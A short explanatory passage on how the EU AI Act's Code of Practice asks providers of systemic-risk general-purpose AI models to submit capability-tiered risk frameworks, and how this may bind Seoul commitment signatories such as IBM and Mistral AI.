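The EU's AI Act puts obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means. Those that follow the Code give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They also estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached.

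The Code may require frameworks from companies that missed the Seoul deadline. IBM and Mistral AI, two of the eight Seoul signatories without a published framework in December 2025, had signed the Code by then, according to the list in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. If either provides a model that falls under the systemic risk rules, it will have to give the AI Office the kind of document it promised in Seoul to publish.
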